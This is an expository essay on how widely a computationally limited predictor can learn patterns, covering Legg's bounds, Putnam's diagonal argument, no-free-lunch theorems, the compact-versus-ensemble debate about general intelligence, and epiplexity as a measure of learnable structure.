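# How widely a limited mind can recognise patterns, and whether general intelligence needs many parts

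## What breadth, budget and architecture mean here

Sequence prediction is the task of guessing the next item in a series from the items so far. Learning theorists use it as a general model of pattern recognition, since a computer stores text, sound and game moves as strings of bits. It provides a simple setting for asking how wide a range of patterns an agent with limited computing power can learn, and whether an agent that learns very many of them must have many parts.

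These three sequences of bits all follow strict rules, and a short program can generate any of them. The first repeats the block 0110 forever. The second writes out the whole numbers in binary without gaps, so 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 becomes 11011100101. The third is pi in binary without the point, which begins 110010010000111111.

A program that looks for repeats finds, after each new bit, the smallest number k such that the data so far repeat every k bits. It then predicts the bit that would continue the repetition. Before it has any data, it guesses 0. On the first sequence it gets the second, third and fifth bits wrong and makes no mistakes after that. The same program learns every repeating sequence, however long the block, because each wrong k eventually fails to fit the data, while the right one always fits.

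The repeat-finder cannot learn the other two sequences, the counting sequence and the digits of pi. Each mistake makes it replace its current k with a larger one. If the mistakes ever stopped, it would keep the same k forever, which is possible only if the sequence repeats. The counting sequence never repeats because it contains longer and longer runs of zeros (1000, 10000, 100000), and the digits of pi never repeat because pi is irrational. The digits of pi also pass standard statistical tests for randomness, and the repeat-finder predicts them about as well as guessing would.

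A different program predicts pi perfectly by counting the bits so far, computing pi to one more bit, and outputting that bit. This program is useless on 0110. A programmer can join the two into a program that compares the data with pi and switches to the repeat-finder at the first discrepancy. The combined program handles both kinds of sequence but takes more code than either program alone.

### Patterns, predictors and breadth

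Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave exact definitions for this setting in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). A predictor is a program that takes any finite string of bits and, after a finite time, outputs one bit as its prediction of the next. It can learn to predict a sequence x₁x₂x₃… if there is some number m such that, for every n ≥ m, its output on x₁…xₙ equals xₙ₊₁. This means the predictor eventually stops making mistakes, but nobody has to know in advance when that will happen or be able to tell that it has.

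That standard is all or nothing, which is too strict for most real data. No one predicts every word of a newspaper. From here on, a pattern is any regularity in data that lets a predictor do better than guessing. Whether a predictor can use a regularity depends on the predictor as well as the data. For example, only one of the two programs above can use the rule behind pi.

Breadth is the range of patterns an agent (any system that predicts or acts) can learn to recognise. It differs from skill. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the professional Go player Lee Sedol in 2016, was very skilled at Go but had almost no breadth. It could plan only over legal Go moves and could not learn any other domain, according to the entry *General intelligence* (last edited in 2025) on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI.

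Description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. It depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant, because a program of fixed length can translate one language into another. Pi has a tiny description length, even though its digits never end and look random. A sequence made by tossing a coin a million times and repeating the results forever has a description length of about a million bits, because any program that generates it must in effect contain those million results.

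The description length of a sequence does not by itself determine whether a given predictor can learn it. The repeat-finder learns the million-bit block, which is vastly more complex than the repeat-finder itself, but fails on pi, which has a shorter description. Legg proved the general point with an even simpler predictor that always outputs 0. It learns any sequence that ends in zeros forever, however complicated the string before them.

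### Three budgets

Legg allowed his predictors unlimited time, storage and data. Real agents have a budget, which here means three quantities that are best kept separate.

The first limit is memory. The repeat-finder has to hold at least one whole block before it can recognise a repeat, so on a machine with a thousand bits of memory it will never learn the block of a million coin tosses, however long it runs.

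A budget can also limit the computation available for each prediction. With known methods, later digits of pi take more work to compute than earlier ones, so if the pi program has a fixed number of steps for each bit, it eventually falls behind, even though it already contains the correct rule.

The remaining quantity is the computation used for learning. The repeat-finder uses it to try one k after another. Once it has the right k, each further prediction takes a single look-up and a check. An agent can therefore need a lot of computation to learn and little to run, or the reverse. It can also often trade one budget for another, as when a table of stored answers saves computation but uses memory.

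The distinction also applies to neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI. A neural network is a very large formula that turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the products, and applies a simple operation such as replacing negative results with zero. Large language models have billions of parameters or more. Training starts with random parameters. The computer runs the network on an example, measures the error, works out which small change to each parameter would reduce it, makes those changes, and moves on to the next example. After training, engineers usually leave the parameters fixed while people use the network. They call the computation used for training "training compute", which is the learning budget, and the computation used to run the finished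 network "inference compute", which is the per-prediction budget.

The procedure that trains a neural network fits into a modest amount of code, but the trained network takes billions of numbers to write down. When one person calls such a system simple and another calls it complicated, the first may be describing the training procedure and the second the trained network.

### Four levels of "one or many"

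The argument over whether intelligence is one thing or many involves the same confusion, because "one" can refer to four different things. It can refer to the objective, which is the quantity that training pushes the system to improve, or to the learning rule, which is the procedure that changes the system in response to data. It can also refer to the designed architecture, which is the set of parts that engineers choose before any learning happens, or to the organisation that an investigator finds after training, which is whether some parts of the system serve some tasks and not others.

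A typical language model is single on the first three levels, at least in its main phase of training. Its one objective is to predict the next fragment of text, one rule adjusts all its parameters, and its architecture is a stack of layers built to the same plan. The trained network could still divide its work in different ways. One group of parameters might handle arithmetic and another French, or both abilities might be spread across all the parameters. The only way to find out is to look inside the network or to disable parts of it and see which abilities suffer.

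Engineers can also change the third level without changing the first two. In a mixture-of-experts model, they replace parts of the network with many parallel sub-networks, and a small router sends each input through only a few of them. The main objective is still to predict text, and the same rule still trains the whole network. The sub-networks are called experts, but whether they specialise in subjects a human would recognise is a question about the fourth level.

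A large number of parts does not show that a system is broad. AlphaGo had several designed parts. DeepMind trained one network first to imitate human players and then to win games, trained another to estimate which side would win from a given position, and combined them with a search procedure that its programmers wrote by hand. AlphaGo had more than one objective and more than one kind of component, but it played only Go.

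Some definitions of general intelligence already assume something about how many parts it has. The LessWrong entry describes a central capability, the sum of an unknown set of factors, that lets humans learn a huge variety of domains that evolution never built into them. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence: Against Linear Models of Intelligence* (2026), a philosophical paper, rejects this kind of picture and defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, not as a unified capacity. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) doubt that the term is worth keeping. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they question whether even humans are truly general and argue that AI should embrace specialisation. A definition by range of achievement is safer for asking how many parts breadth requires,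 because it does not assume an answer.

### The compact and ensemble hypotheses

*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* (2022) offers two hypotheses that help frame the question of whether general intelligence needs many parts. The essay is by DragonGod, a pseudonymous LessWrong contributor whose profile describes a master's student in theoretical computer science. It takes general intelligence to be efficient optimisation across many domains, where an optimiser is a process that searches for whatever scores well on some measure.

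Under the compact hypothesis, some optimisers work across the domains of the real world without being assembled from narrower ones. They need not work in every conceivable mathematical domain, but they must be efficient, because even blind random search eventually solves any problem with finitely many candidate answers, and that would not count as intelligence. Under the ensemble hypothesis, such undivided optimisers are hopelessly inefficient, not general enough, or nonexistent. Apparent general ability instead comes from selecting, generating and combining many narrow optimisers, not necessarily one per domain.

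"Compact" here means having few parts, not having a short description. AIXI, a theoretical agent due to the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, can be defined in a line or two, yet it works by weighing every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, and DragonGod counts it as an ensemble. An argument that general intelligence must have a long description would not show that it must have many parts.

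DragonGod leaned towards the ensemble hypothesis, citing specialised regions in the human brain and the "no free lunch" theorems about search, but labelled the essay exploratory and unconfident.

A reply beneath the essay objected that two classes were too few. It proposed three:

- A "simple" agent applies one process to every task and needs no internal adaptation.
- A "universally adaptable" agent needs special-purpose processes for particular kinds of task, but can build them as the tasks come along.
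- An "ensemble specialized" agent has its special-purpose processes already and can do little beyond them.

DragonGod answered that "ensemble" had mostly meant the universally adaptable agent, and that a fixed set of specialists had never seemed a serious candidate because the world contains too many possible problems. Another reader asked which part of the agent would learn a new task if every part were a finished specialist. The reply treated the difference between adaptable and fixed as a matter of degree, with humans somewhere in between. This seems right, since people can learn to read, which is too recent an ability for evolution to have built a dedicated organ for it, but cannot learn to see ultraviolet.

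The literature offers three competing answers to the question of architecture, which correspond loosely to the classes in the reply. The first is that one principle is enough. This fits the simple agent if "principle" means one process at work on every task. If it means one objective or one learning rule, the universally adaptable agent fits too. The second is that designers must build several interacting components. This is closest to the fixed ensemble, since engineers choose the parts before learning starts, but the parts they propose can usually learn and are supposed to help one another. The third is that one learner forms its own specialists, which is what the universally adaptable agent does.

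### What depends on the answer

The distinction matters in practice because it affects transfer, the extent to which getting better at one thing makes an agent better at others. DragonGod argues that in a compact world, better prediction in one domain carries over reliably to many more, including new ones, whereas in an ensemble world an agent has to learn each new domain to predict well in it. DragonGod concludes that better algorithms should increase AI capability far more steeply if the compact hypothesis is true, and that a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in capability is much less likely if it is false, but calls the analysis behind this oversimplified.

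The LessWrong entry on general intelligence describes the same issue in terms of the distance between skills. Driving a blue car and driving a red car are practically one skill, while playing noughts and crosses has little in common with sorting pictures of cats. Most pairs that people argue about lie somewhere between. The entry's main reason for expecting short distances is that humans outdo chimpanzees at sailing, smithing and sword-fighting, though evolution didn't prepare them for any of these separately, so the tasks must share some underlying work. This is a decent argument for shared work, but it doesn't favour the compact hypothesis, because a general ability to build specialists would give humans the same advantage.

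According to the reply, learning also transfers in an adaptable agent, because improving the part that builds its specialists benefits every future specialist. The reply added that not everything a simple agent learns transfers either. Much of what a chess player learns concerns particular arrangements of chess pieces, which is no help at Go, however it was learned. DragonGod accepted that the builder can improve but held that this is a different kind of gain, because a better builder helps the agent learn the next domain faster without making it more accurate in all the domains it has already learned.

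A better builder reduces the computation spent on learning, once for each new domain, while a better universal process would raise accuracy in every domain at once. A commenter on the essay asked why an AI should not learn all the domains, given that it can run many copies in parallel. The ensemble hypothesis allows this, but the agent would need memory for each domain as well as computation to learn it, and the total amount depends on how much the domains have in common.

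## Why no predictor can learn every pattern, and what breadth costs

A programmer who had joined the repeat-finder to the pi program could keep adding routines, one for each new kind of sequence, hoping to build a program that learns every sequence a computer can generate. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that no such program exists. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, an attempt to write formal rules for learning from experience, but his argument applies to any predictor.

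### Putnam's diagonal argument

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of the argument that applies to predictors that output a probability for each possible next bit. Putnam set two conditions for a universal predictor. It must be reliable, meaning that the probability it assigns to the correct next bit must approach 1 on every sequence that a program can generate. It must also be computable, meaning that a program can carry it out, because otherwise nobody could use it.

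Suppose some predictor meets both conditions. The following recipe then produces a sequence:

1. Run the predictor before it has any data. At least one of the two bits gets a probability of ½ or less. Write that bit down, choosing 0 if there is a tie.
2. Run the predictor on the bits written so far, and again write down a bit to which it gives ½ or less.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

A program can follow this recipe by running the predictor, which is itself a program, and comparing two numbers. The sequence is therefore computable, and a reliable predictor would have to learn it. But the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above ½, so it never does better than a coin toss. Therefore, no predictor can meet both conditions.

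The resulting "diagonal" sequence can be simple enough for a child to continue. With no data, the repeat-finder predicts 0, so the recipe writes 1. The repeat-finder then predicts another 1, and the recipe writes 0. After 10, the repeat-finder treats those two bits as the repeating block and predicts 1, so the recipe writes 0. After 100, it treats those three bits as the block and again predicts 1. The same thing happens at every later step, so the recipe keeps writing 0. The result is 1000000…, and the repeat-finder gets every bit wrong.

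The predictor that always outputs 0 makes only one mistake on this sequence, so a programmer could add that rule to the repeat-finder. But the enlarged program is still a computable predictor, so the recipe produces a new sequence that it fails to learn.

A predictor can meet the first condition if it doesn't have to meet the second. A suitably weighted average of all computable predictors is reliable on every computable sequence, but no program can compute it, because no program can list exactly those predictors that always return an answer. Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin developed a variant whose forecasts a computer can approximate ever more closely, though it can never determine how close it is. Sterkenburg doubts that this helps, because an agent has to stop approximating at some point and act. If a program decides when to stop, the agent is using an ordinary computable predictor, and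 Putnam's argument applies again. The advice to approximate the ideal is also of little use to an engineer, since every computable predictor approximates some version of it.

### How long a broad predictor must be

Learning every sequence that is simple enough is a more modest goal. Legg found that a predictor must be about n bits long to learn every sequence with a description length of at most n bits.

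Putnam's recipe turns any predictor p into a program for a sequence ω that p cannot learn. The recipe takes the same amount of code, c bits, for every predictor. The description length of ω, K(ω), is therefore at most K(p) + c, where K(p) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions as p. If p learns every sequence with a description length up to n, then K(ω) > n, so K(p) > n − c. A short predictor can still learn some very complex sequences, as the repeat-finder does, but it cannot learn all the sequences up to a complexity far above its own length.

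Legg also proved that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough. The obvious design can wait forever for output. It runs every program of up to n bits, discards those whose output disagrees with the data, and predicts whatever a surviving program writes next. Some programs write a few bits and then nothing more. No general method can distinguish these from slow programs, so a predictor that waited for all of them would never make a prediction.

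His solution was to store in the predictor the number h of programs of up to n bits that go on writing forever. After seeing k bits, the predictor runs all the programs in parallel until h of them have written k + 1 bits each. It then looks among those h for a program whose first k bits match the data, and outputs that program's next bit. If matching programs give different next bits, it uses the program that comes first in a fixed order. When k is small, the h programs may include some that will later stop writing. Once k is large enough, those have dropped out and the data have ruled out every program that generates a different sequence, so the predictor makes no more mistakes.

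There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 strings of up to n bits, so h is smaller than 2ⁿ⁺¹, and a standard code stores it in about n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits. For n = 30 that comes to 31 + 9.9, or about 41 bits, plus a constant for the routine that runs the programs. At this scale the constants matter. *No Free Lunch versus Occam’s Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) puts similar constants in its own theorem at around 100 to 500. If c is about that large, a lower bound of 30 − c excludes nothing, and the bound only starts to exclude predictors when n runs into the hundreds or thousands.

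The predictor is short, at 41 bits, but its running time is an obstacle to breadth. It runs up to 2,147,483,647 programs in parallel and cannot answer until the slowest of the h programs has written its next bit. As n grows, the longest wait grows faster than any computable function.

Nobody could write down the predictor for large n either, because no program can compute h for every n. Legg proved the stronger result that beyond some value of n, which he put on the order of 1,000, no particular program can be proved from a consistent system of axioms to learn every sequence up to n. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one and then output the predictor. The search program would need only a constant amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to specify n, so it would describe the predictor in far fewer than n bits, which contradicts the lower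 bound.

### Short programs that take too long

The lower bound also applies to running time. Flipping a bit takes almost no time, so a program can generate the diagonal sequence in hardly more time per bit than the predictor takes. Legg pointed out that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to some limit on computation must therefore need about that much computation or more. The same reasoning works for memory.

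However, a predictor can be very short if it is allowed to run far longer than the programs it predicts. After seeing n bits of data, one such predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, keeps those whose output matches the data, and predicts the next bit using the first of them in a fixed order. Legg proved that it learns every sequence for which some program writes the nth bit within 2ⁿ steps for all sufficiently large n. These sequences include pi and almost anything else a person could want to compute. The limits on program length and number of steps both grow with the data, so the predictor's code does not have to store any particular n, and its length is a small constant.

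After 30 bits, this predictor runs about 2³¹ programs for 2³¹ steps each to make a single prediction. That is 4.6 × 10¹⁸ steps, which would take about 146 years at a billion steps per second. Each further bit multiplies the time by four.

The two results are compatible because this predictor's own diagonal sequence takes too long to generate, so it falls outside the set the predictor learns. The sequences that force a predictor to be long take more than 2ⁿ steps to produce their nth bit, and the proof still works with a limit that grows even faster. In practice, nobody will ever compute many bits of such a sequence. A predictor can learn a wider range of the sequences that real computers produce without needing more code, but it may need an impossible amount of time. Legg recognised that his framework becomes trivial if it limits only the programs that generate the data, so he suggested also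 limiting the predictors and asking how quickly they learn.

### The price of a mixture

Running every program is the crudest way to predict many kinds of pattern. A more practical way is to average a finite pool of predictors. This mixture gives each predictor a starting weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of their probabilities. After each bit, it multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave to the bit, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. Suppose two predictors start with weights of ½, and one assigns probability 0.9 to the bit that comes while the other assigns 0.5. The mixture assigns that bit probability 0.7, and the new weights are about 0.64 and 0.36.

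Learning theorists often score predictions by log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability a predictor gave to the bit that occurred. If the predictor gave that bit a probability of 0.5, the loss is 1 bit. At 0.9 the loss is about 0.15 bits, and at 1 it is zero. Regret is a predictor's total loss minus that of a chosen comparison predictor on the same data.

The bound on a mixture's regret, which Sterkenburg sets out, takes two lines to derive. Probabilities of successive bits multiply, so a predictor's total loss is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the whole string x. Write μᵢ(x) for the probability from predictor i and wᵢ for its starting weight. The mixture then gives x the probability

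ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + … ≥ wᵢμᵢ(x),

because no term in the sum is negative. Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of predictor i − log₂ wᵢ.

The regret against any member of the pool, including whichever turns out best, is therefore at most −log₂ of that member's starting weight. This bound holds for every string and does not grow with the string's length.

An equally weighted mixture of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) predictors loses at most 20 bits more than the best of them over the whole run, which is negligible on a million bits of data. Doubling the number of predictors raises this bound by one bit. But a straightforward mixture runs every predictor at every step, so it needs about a million times the computation of one predictor, and doubling the number of predictors doubles the computation.

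A mixture of this kind is itself a computable predictor, so Putnam's recipe defeats it too. On the diagonal sequence that the recipe builds against it, the mixture loses at least 1 bit at each step. By the regret bound, each of the million members then loses at least t − 20 bits over t steps, so none of them predicts the sequence well either.

Following only the predictor with the highest current weight saves an agent little computation, because all the others have to keep predicting to show whether the leader is still ahead. It can also produce much more error than a full mixture of the predictors. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) compares the two methods when one predictor in the pool describes the true source of the data. Total error here is the sum of squared differences between the square roots of the predicted and true probabilities.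 If the true predictor starts with weight w, the mixture's expected total error is at most ln(1/w), while the paper's bound for following the leader is 21/w. With 2²⁰ equally weighted predictors, these bounds are about 14 and 22 million. Following the leader often does much better than its bound, but in some constructed cases its error does grow in proportion to 1/w.

A mixture could need less computation if its predictors shared work. Suppose the data come in frames of 20 bits, and each predictor has a fixed forecast for each of the 20 positions, either 0 with probability 0.9 or 1 with probability 0.9. This gives 2²⁰ possible predictors. The choice of forecast at one position doesn't affect the others, so with equal starting weights the sum for ξ(x) factorises into a product of 20 sums, one for each position. A program can therefore keep 20 pairs of weights instead of about a million weights,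 and update one pair after each bit. Its predictions are exactly those of the full mixture, so the 20-bit bound still holds. Context Tree Weighting, which Legg lists among the powerful general predictors that computers can run, uses a related factorisation.

The repeat-finder also saves work, in a different way. A bank of 2²⁰ predictors, each with a fixed block length, would need about a million look-ups per bit. The repeat-finder covers the same sequences with a single loop that tests one block length at a time. It is more fragile than a mixture of predictors that allow for errors, because one corrupted bit makes it permanently discard the right block length, while the mixture would only reduce a weight. Neither method saves work if the predictors in a pool have nothing in common.

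### The no-free-lunch dispute

The size of the pool an agent needs depends on which patterns it will meet. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and others proved that every learning method performs equally well on average over all possible problems of a given type. These "no free lunch" theorems seem to rule out any general answer to how large the pool must be.

Lattimore and Hutter give a version for classification, the task of labelling items after seeing some examples. Three items with two possible labels can be labelled in eight ways. Once a learner has seen the labels of two items, two labellings remain, and they disagree about the third item, so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other. The same holds for any finite set of items. Averaged over all labellings with equal weight, every method gets half the unseen items wrong, or nine tenths if there are ten labels.

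Because these theorems weight all possible histories equally, they only weakly support the claim people often cite them to prove, that designers must build a separate algorithm for each domain. If the sky has been blue every day for a thousand years, equal weighting makes green as likely as blue tomorrow. It also gives nearly all the weight to noise. A thousand items have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible two-way labellings, but there are fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ programs shorter than 900 bits, so fewer than one labelling in 2¹⁰⁰ has a description that short. An agent that fails to learn the rest loses nothing it could use.

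Lattimore and Hutter propose giving more weight to labellings with short descriptions. They prove that some method then does better than chance, but call this result "extremely weak". It guarantees only an error below one half, and only when the learner has seen all but a fixed number of the items in a very large set. They prove a stronger result for a learner that always picks the simplest labelling consistent with its examples. If the true labelling has a description of K bits, and the learner sees a small random fraction θ of n items, its error is at most roughly 2K/(nθ). For a rule of 5,000 bits and a million items with a tenth of the labels known, this bound is about 10 per cent. No program can find the simplest labelling in every case, so a real learner would have to approximate this one.

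Even this learner needs suitable examples. Suppose the items are the sixteen strings of four bits, and each string's label is its first bit. If the learner sees only the eight strings that start with 0, the simplest rule that fits them is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. A random selection of eight strings would almost certainly include some that start with 0 and some that start with 1.

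Researchers also disagree about what counts as simple. Lattimore and Hutter call their preference universal because it does not favour one kind of structured problem over another. Sterkenburg points out that every computable predictor favours short descriptions in some language, and that changing the language can change the description length of a given finite string by an arbitrarily large amount. A designer who builds in a preference for simplicity must therefore still choose which patterns the agent will learn easily. He seems right about this, at least for an agent with limited data and time, which cannot ignore a large difference in description length. However, his objection does not justify the equal weighting.

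DragonGod gives the ensemble camp's different reply in *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, which accepts that the world has structure but treats this as a matter of degree. DragonGod argues that the more structure a learner can exploit, the more the best general method will resemble one undivided process. Since human intelligence looks like an ensemble, the world may have too little structure for a learner to escape the no-free-lunch theorems completely. One example is weak support for this conclusion. DragonGod also concedes that evolution may have begun with an ensemble and had no route to a compact design, in which case the human brain is weak evidence about which designs the world allows.

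A reader replied with a comparison that undermines the link between structure and compactness. It involves searching two landscapes for their highest point. The first is a single broad hill covered in random bumps. The bumps make it hard to exploit, but the best available method, modelling the hill, is simple. The second is a nearly flat plain with a hundred tall, sharp spikes. A searcher who knows the spikes can exploit them extremely well, but has to deal with each one separately. The second landscape therefore has plenty of structure and still rewards having many methods.

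The reader suspected that the real world has simple underlying laws, but that historical accidents make them show up differently in different places. The best agent might then have one general way of learning specialised methods. This seems plausible, but the theorems don't support it or either of DragonGod's hypotheses, because they concern an average over all problems, and the disagreement is about how much the problems in this world have in common.

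### A long program need not have many parts

Legg's lower bound gives no reason to prefer designs with many components, as his construction shows. The predictor that learns everything up to n bits is a short fixed routine plus the single number h, which makes up nearly all of its length for large n. h has no separate parts for different kinds of sequence. If h were too large by one, the predictor would eventually wait forever and fail on every sequence.

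However, this predictor runs an enormous number of programs, and DragonGod would presumably count it as an ensemble, like AIXI. Whether it is one thing or many depends on whether we count the pieces of its code or the processes it runs. The lower bound limits only the length of the code, so a giant table, a network with no internal divisions and a library of separate specialists could all satisfy it.

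The theorem also covers every sequence up to n bits, whereas an agent needs to learn only those it will meet. A restricted set can take far less to learn, even if it is infinite, as the repeat-finder shows. The lower bound depends on one sequence built to defeat the predictor, and there is no obvious reason for that sequence to occur in nature.

In a game where one player tries to predict the other's next bit, an opponent with a copy of the predictor can win every round by running it first and choosing the opposite of its guess. This produces the diagonal sequence and takes hardly more computation than the predictor uses, so the sequence is a practical concern for any agent whose rivals can simulate it.

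Limited resources are a better reason than length to expect separate parts, but only for some sets of patterns. In the example with 20-bit frames, the efficient version of the mixture has twenty small, independent parts, while for repeating blocks it is a single loop. Each replaces about a million predictors, and they are organised differently only because the patterns in each set have different things in common.

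## What an observer with limited time can and cannot see

Putnam's recipe builds a sequence that defeats one predictor, but a slightly different predictor can learn that sequence easily. Cryptographers use pseudorandom generators, which are short, fast programs whose output seems to defeat every fast predictor. A pseudorandom generator takes a short string of truly random bits, called the seed, and stretches it into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses.

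### Short rules that look like noise

A program is "fast" here if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length, such as the square or cube. To test a generator, we give a program either the generator's output or the same number of coin tosses, and it answers 1 or 0. Its advantage is the difference between how often it answers 1 in the two cases. The generator is pseudorandom if every fast program's advantage shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and so on as the seed length k grows. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a generator is pseudorandom exactly when no fast program that has seen the output so far can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance.

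Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are fast to compute but that no fast program can reverse except on a negligible share of inputs. The evidence that they exist is that cryptographers have failed for decades to break the best candidates. Programmers rely on pseudorandom generators daily. For example, the numerical library JAX makes its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

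Suppose a generator stretches a 128-bit seed into a million bits. An observer who knows the generator and has unlimited time can run it on all 2¹²⁸ seeds and discard those whose output doesn't match the data. Soon after the 128th bit, only the right seed is likely to remain, and the observer can use it to predict every later bit. The string therefore contains 128 bits of information for this observer. But at a billion billion seeds per second, the search would take about 11 trillion years. An observer with limited time can do no better than guess each bit, so the string contains about a million bits of information for that observer.

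A mixture with one predictor for each seed would have a regret of at most 128 bits, but it would have to run 2¹²⁸ predictors. Legg showed that a predictor needs about as much computation as the programs it predicts. If pseudorandom generators exist, it can need vastly more, so a short, fast program can generate a pattern that no agent with a realistic amount of computation could recognise.

### Separating structure from noise

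Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turn this dependence on the observer into a measurement. They consider all programs that can assign a probability to any possible dataset, and draw samples from the same distribution, within a time limit T. Among these they choose the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here X is the data, |P| is the program's length in bits, and the second term is its expected log loss on the data. The two parts of the minimum get separate names:

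S_T(X) = |P*| is the epiplexity, the structure that the observer can extract.

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)] is the time-bounded entropy, the part that stays unpredictable.

For a million bits of data, a very short program that gives every bit a probability of ½ has a loss of a million bits. If a 5,000-bit program reduces the loss to 800,000 bits, the total of code and loss falls to 805,000. Adding another 50,000 bits of code to save only 30,000 bits of loss would raise the total to 825,000. If no other program has a lower total than 805,000, the epiplexity is 5,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 800,000 bits.

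Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program for them is short. Endless repetition of 01 has almost none of either. A longer time limit cannot raise the sum of the two, because every program allowed before is still allowed, but it can move bits from either one to the other.

Finzi and colleagues prove that, on this measure, pseudorandom data look like coin tosses to a fast observer. Suppose a generator produces n bits, and no fast test can distinguish them from random bits with an advantage above ε. Then their time-bounded entropy for polynomial-time observers is more than n − 2 − nε, and their epiplexity is at most a constant plus nε. For a million bits and an advantage of at most one in a billion, the entropy is at most about two bits below one million bits.

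Their proof turns any good predictor into a test that tells the generator's output from truly random strings. Suppose a fast program often gave the generator's output a probability at least 2ᵗ times the chance of coin tosses producing it. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most one string in 2ᵗ can get a probability that high. Truly random strings would therefore rarely get one, while the generator's output often would. Checking for such a high probability would then be a fast way to tell the two apart, which the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out.

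Proving that some data have a lot of structure is harder. Assuming one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues show that there are data of length n whose epiplexity is at least proportional to log n. Ignoring an unknown constant factor, that is about 20 bits for a million bits of data, which they call very modest. The proof uses functions scrambled by a secret key. A program that stores the key can predict the data, while any program without it predicts well for only a tiny share of keys. Because there are few short programs, there must be at least one key for which none of them predicts well. We can't tell from the proof which key that is, and the successful program only has to store that one long key. This is structure in the sense of description length, but it doesn't show whether a predictor needs many different patterns.

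### Estimating structure from a training run

No one can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks instead. Counting the bits in a network's parameters would greatly overstate what it has learned, because a large network has billions of parameters even when it has seen little data. Their simpler method uses the training loss. Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical random networks. The sender encodes each piece of data using the current network, and both then train on it, so their networks stay identical. By the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network. Subtracting the bits needed to encode the data with the finished network from the total bits sent gives an estimate of the network's own description length.

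On a graph of loss against data, this estimate is the area between the curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 3 bits per item to 1 over a million items, the average excess over the final level is 1 bit per item, and the estimate is a million bits. The estimate is large only if the network keeps improving for a long time. It is zero for noise, because the loss never falls, and small for a trivial pattern, because the loss falls at once.

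This method subtracts one upper bound from another, so the result is not necessarily a bound itself. A second method trains a "student" network on samples from a "teacher" network and adds up how far their predictions differ at each step. It gives an actual program with a known running time, but takes two to ten times as long as the first method. The first method's estimate is usually several times larger, although the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order. Even the second method finds only the best program that this kind of training can reach.

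That limitation matters in their experiments on cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at every step based on their own value and the values of their two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules. Finzi and colleagues gave transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, a row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later. They estimated both quantities for a test set of 100 million cells.

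| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | periodic | low | low |
| 30 | chaotic | high | low |
| 54 | complex, partly predictable | medium | high |

Rules 15, 30 and 54 have equally short descriptions and take equally long to run, but the networks learned rule 15 almost at once, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving slowly on rule 54. This is good evidence that the length of a rule is a poor guide to how much a network will learn from its output.

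This result is weaker evidence about epiplexity as defined. Simulating 48 steps of a 64-cell row takes 3,072 cell updates, or about 5 billion for the whole test set, which is less computation than training even a small network. A few lines of ordinary code could predict rule 30 perfectly within the same time limit, so under the definition its time-bounded entropy should be close to zero. The networks probably did not learn this solution because they had to produce their output after at most nine blocks of layers and could not store the intermediate rows. Finzi and colleagues list the fixed architecture among their sources of error and expect it to matter little in most cases, but here it completely changes the answer.

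### Text, images and usefulness

The same methods may explain why training on text prepares a network for far more other tasks than training on images does. Finzi and colleagues compared web text, chess game records and small greyscale images. Their networks had up to 160 million parameters and trained on up to 5 billion tokens (single characters or pixels), with a limit of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest, even though the images had the most information in total. More than 99 per cent of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as the exact brightness of each pixel.

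They also extrapolated to a trillion tokens using published formulas for how loss falls with more data and larger networks. Putting their fitted constants into their formula for unlimited compute gives about 90 billion bits of structure for text and 5 billion for 32-by-32 images. Recoding the images into larger visual units raises the image figure to about 14 billion, so the gap between text and images depends partly on how engineers divide the data into units. Noguer i Alonso (2026), who adapts the idea to markets in *Financial Epiplexity*, therefore treats the quantity as a property of a representation of data for a particular task, rather than of the raw data alone.

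Extra structure is not always useful. In a chess experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained some networks to read a game's moves and then its final position, and others to read the final position first and then work out the moves. The second order gave a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the networks trained in this order were better at judging who was winning but no better at solving chess puzzles.

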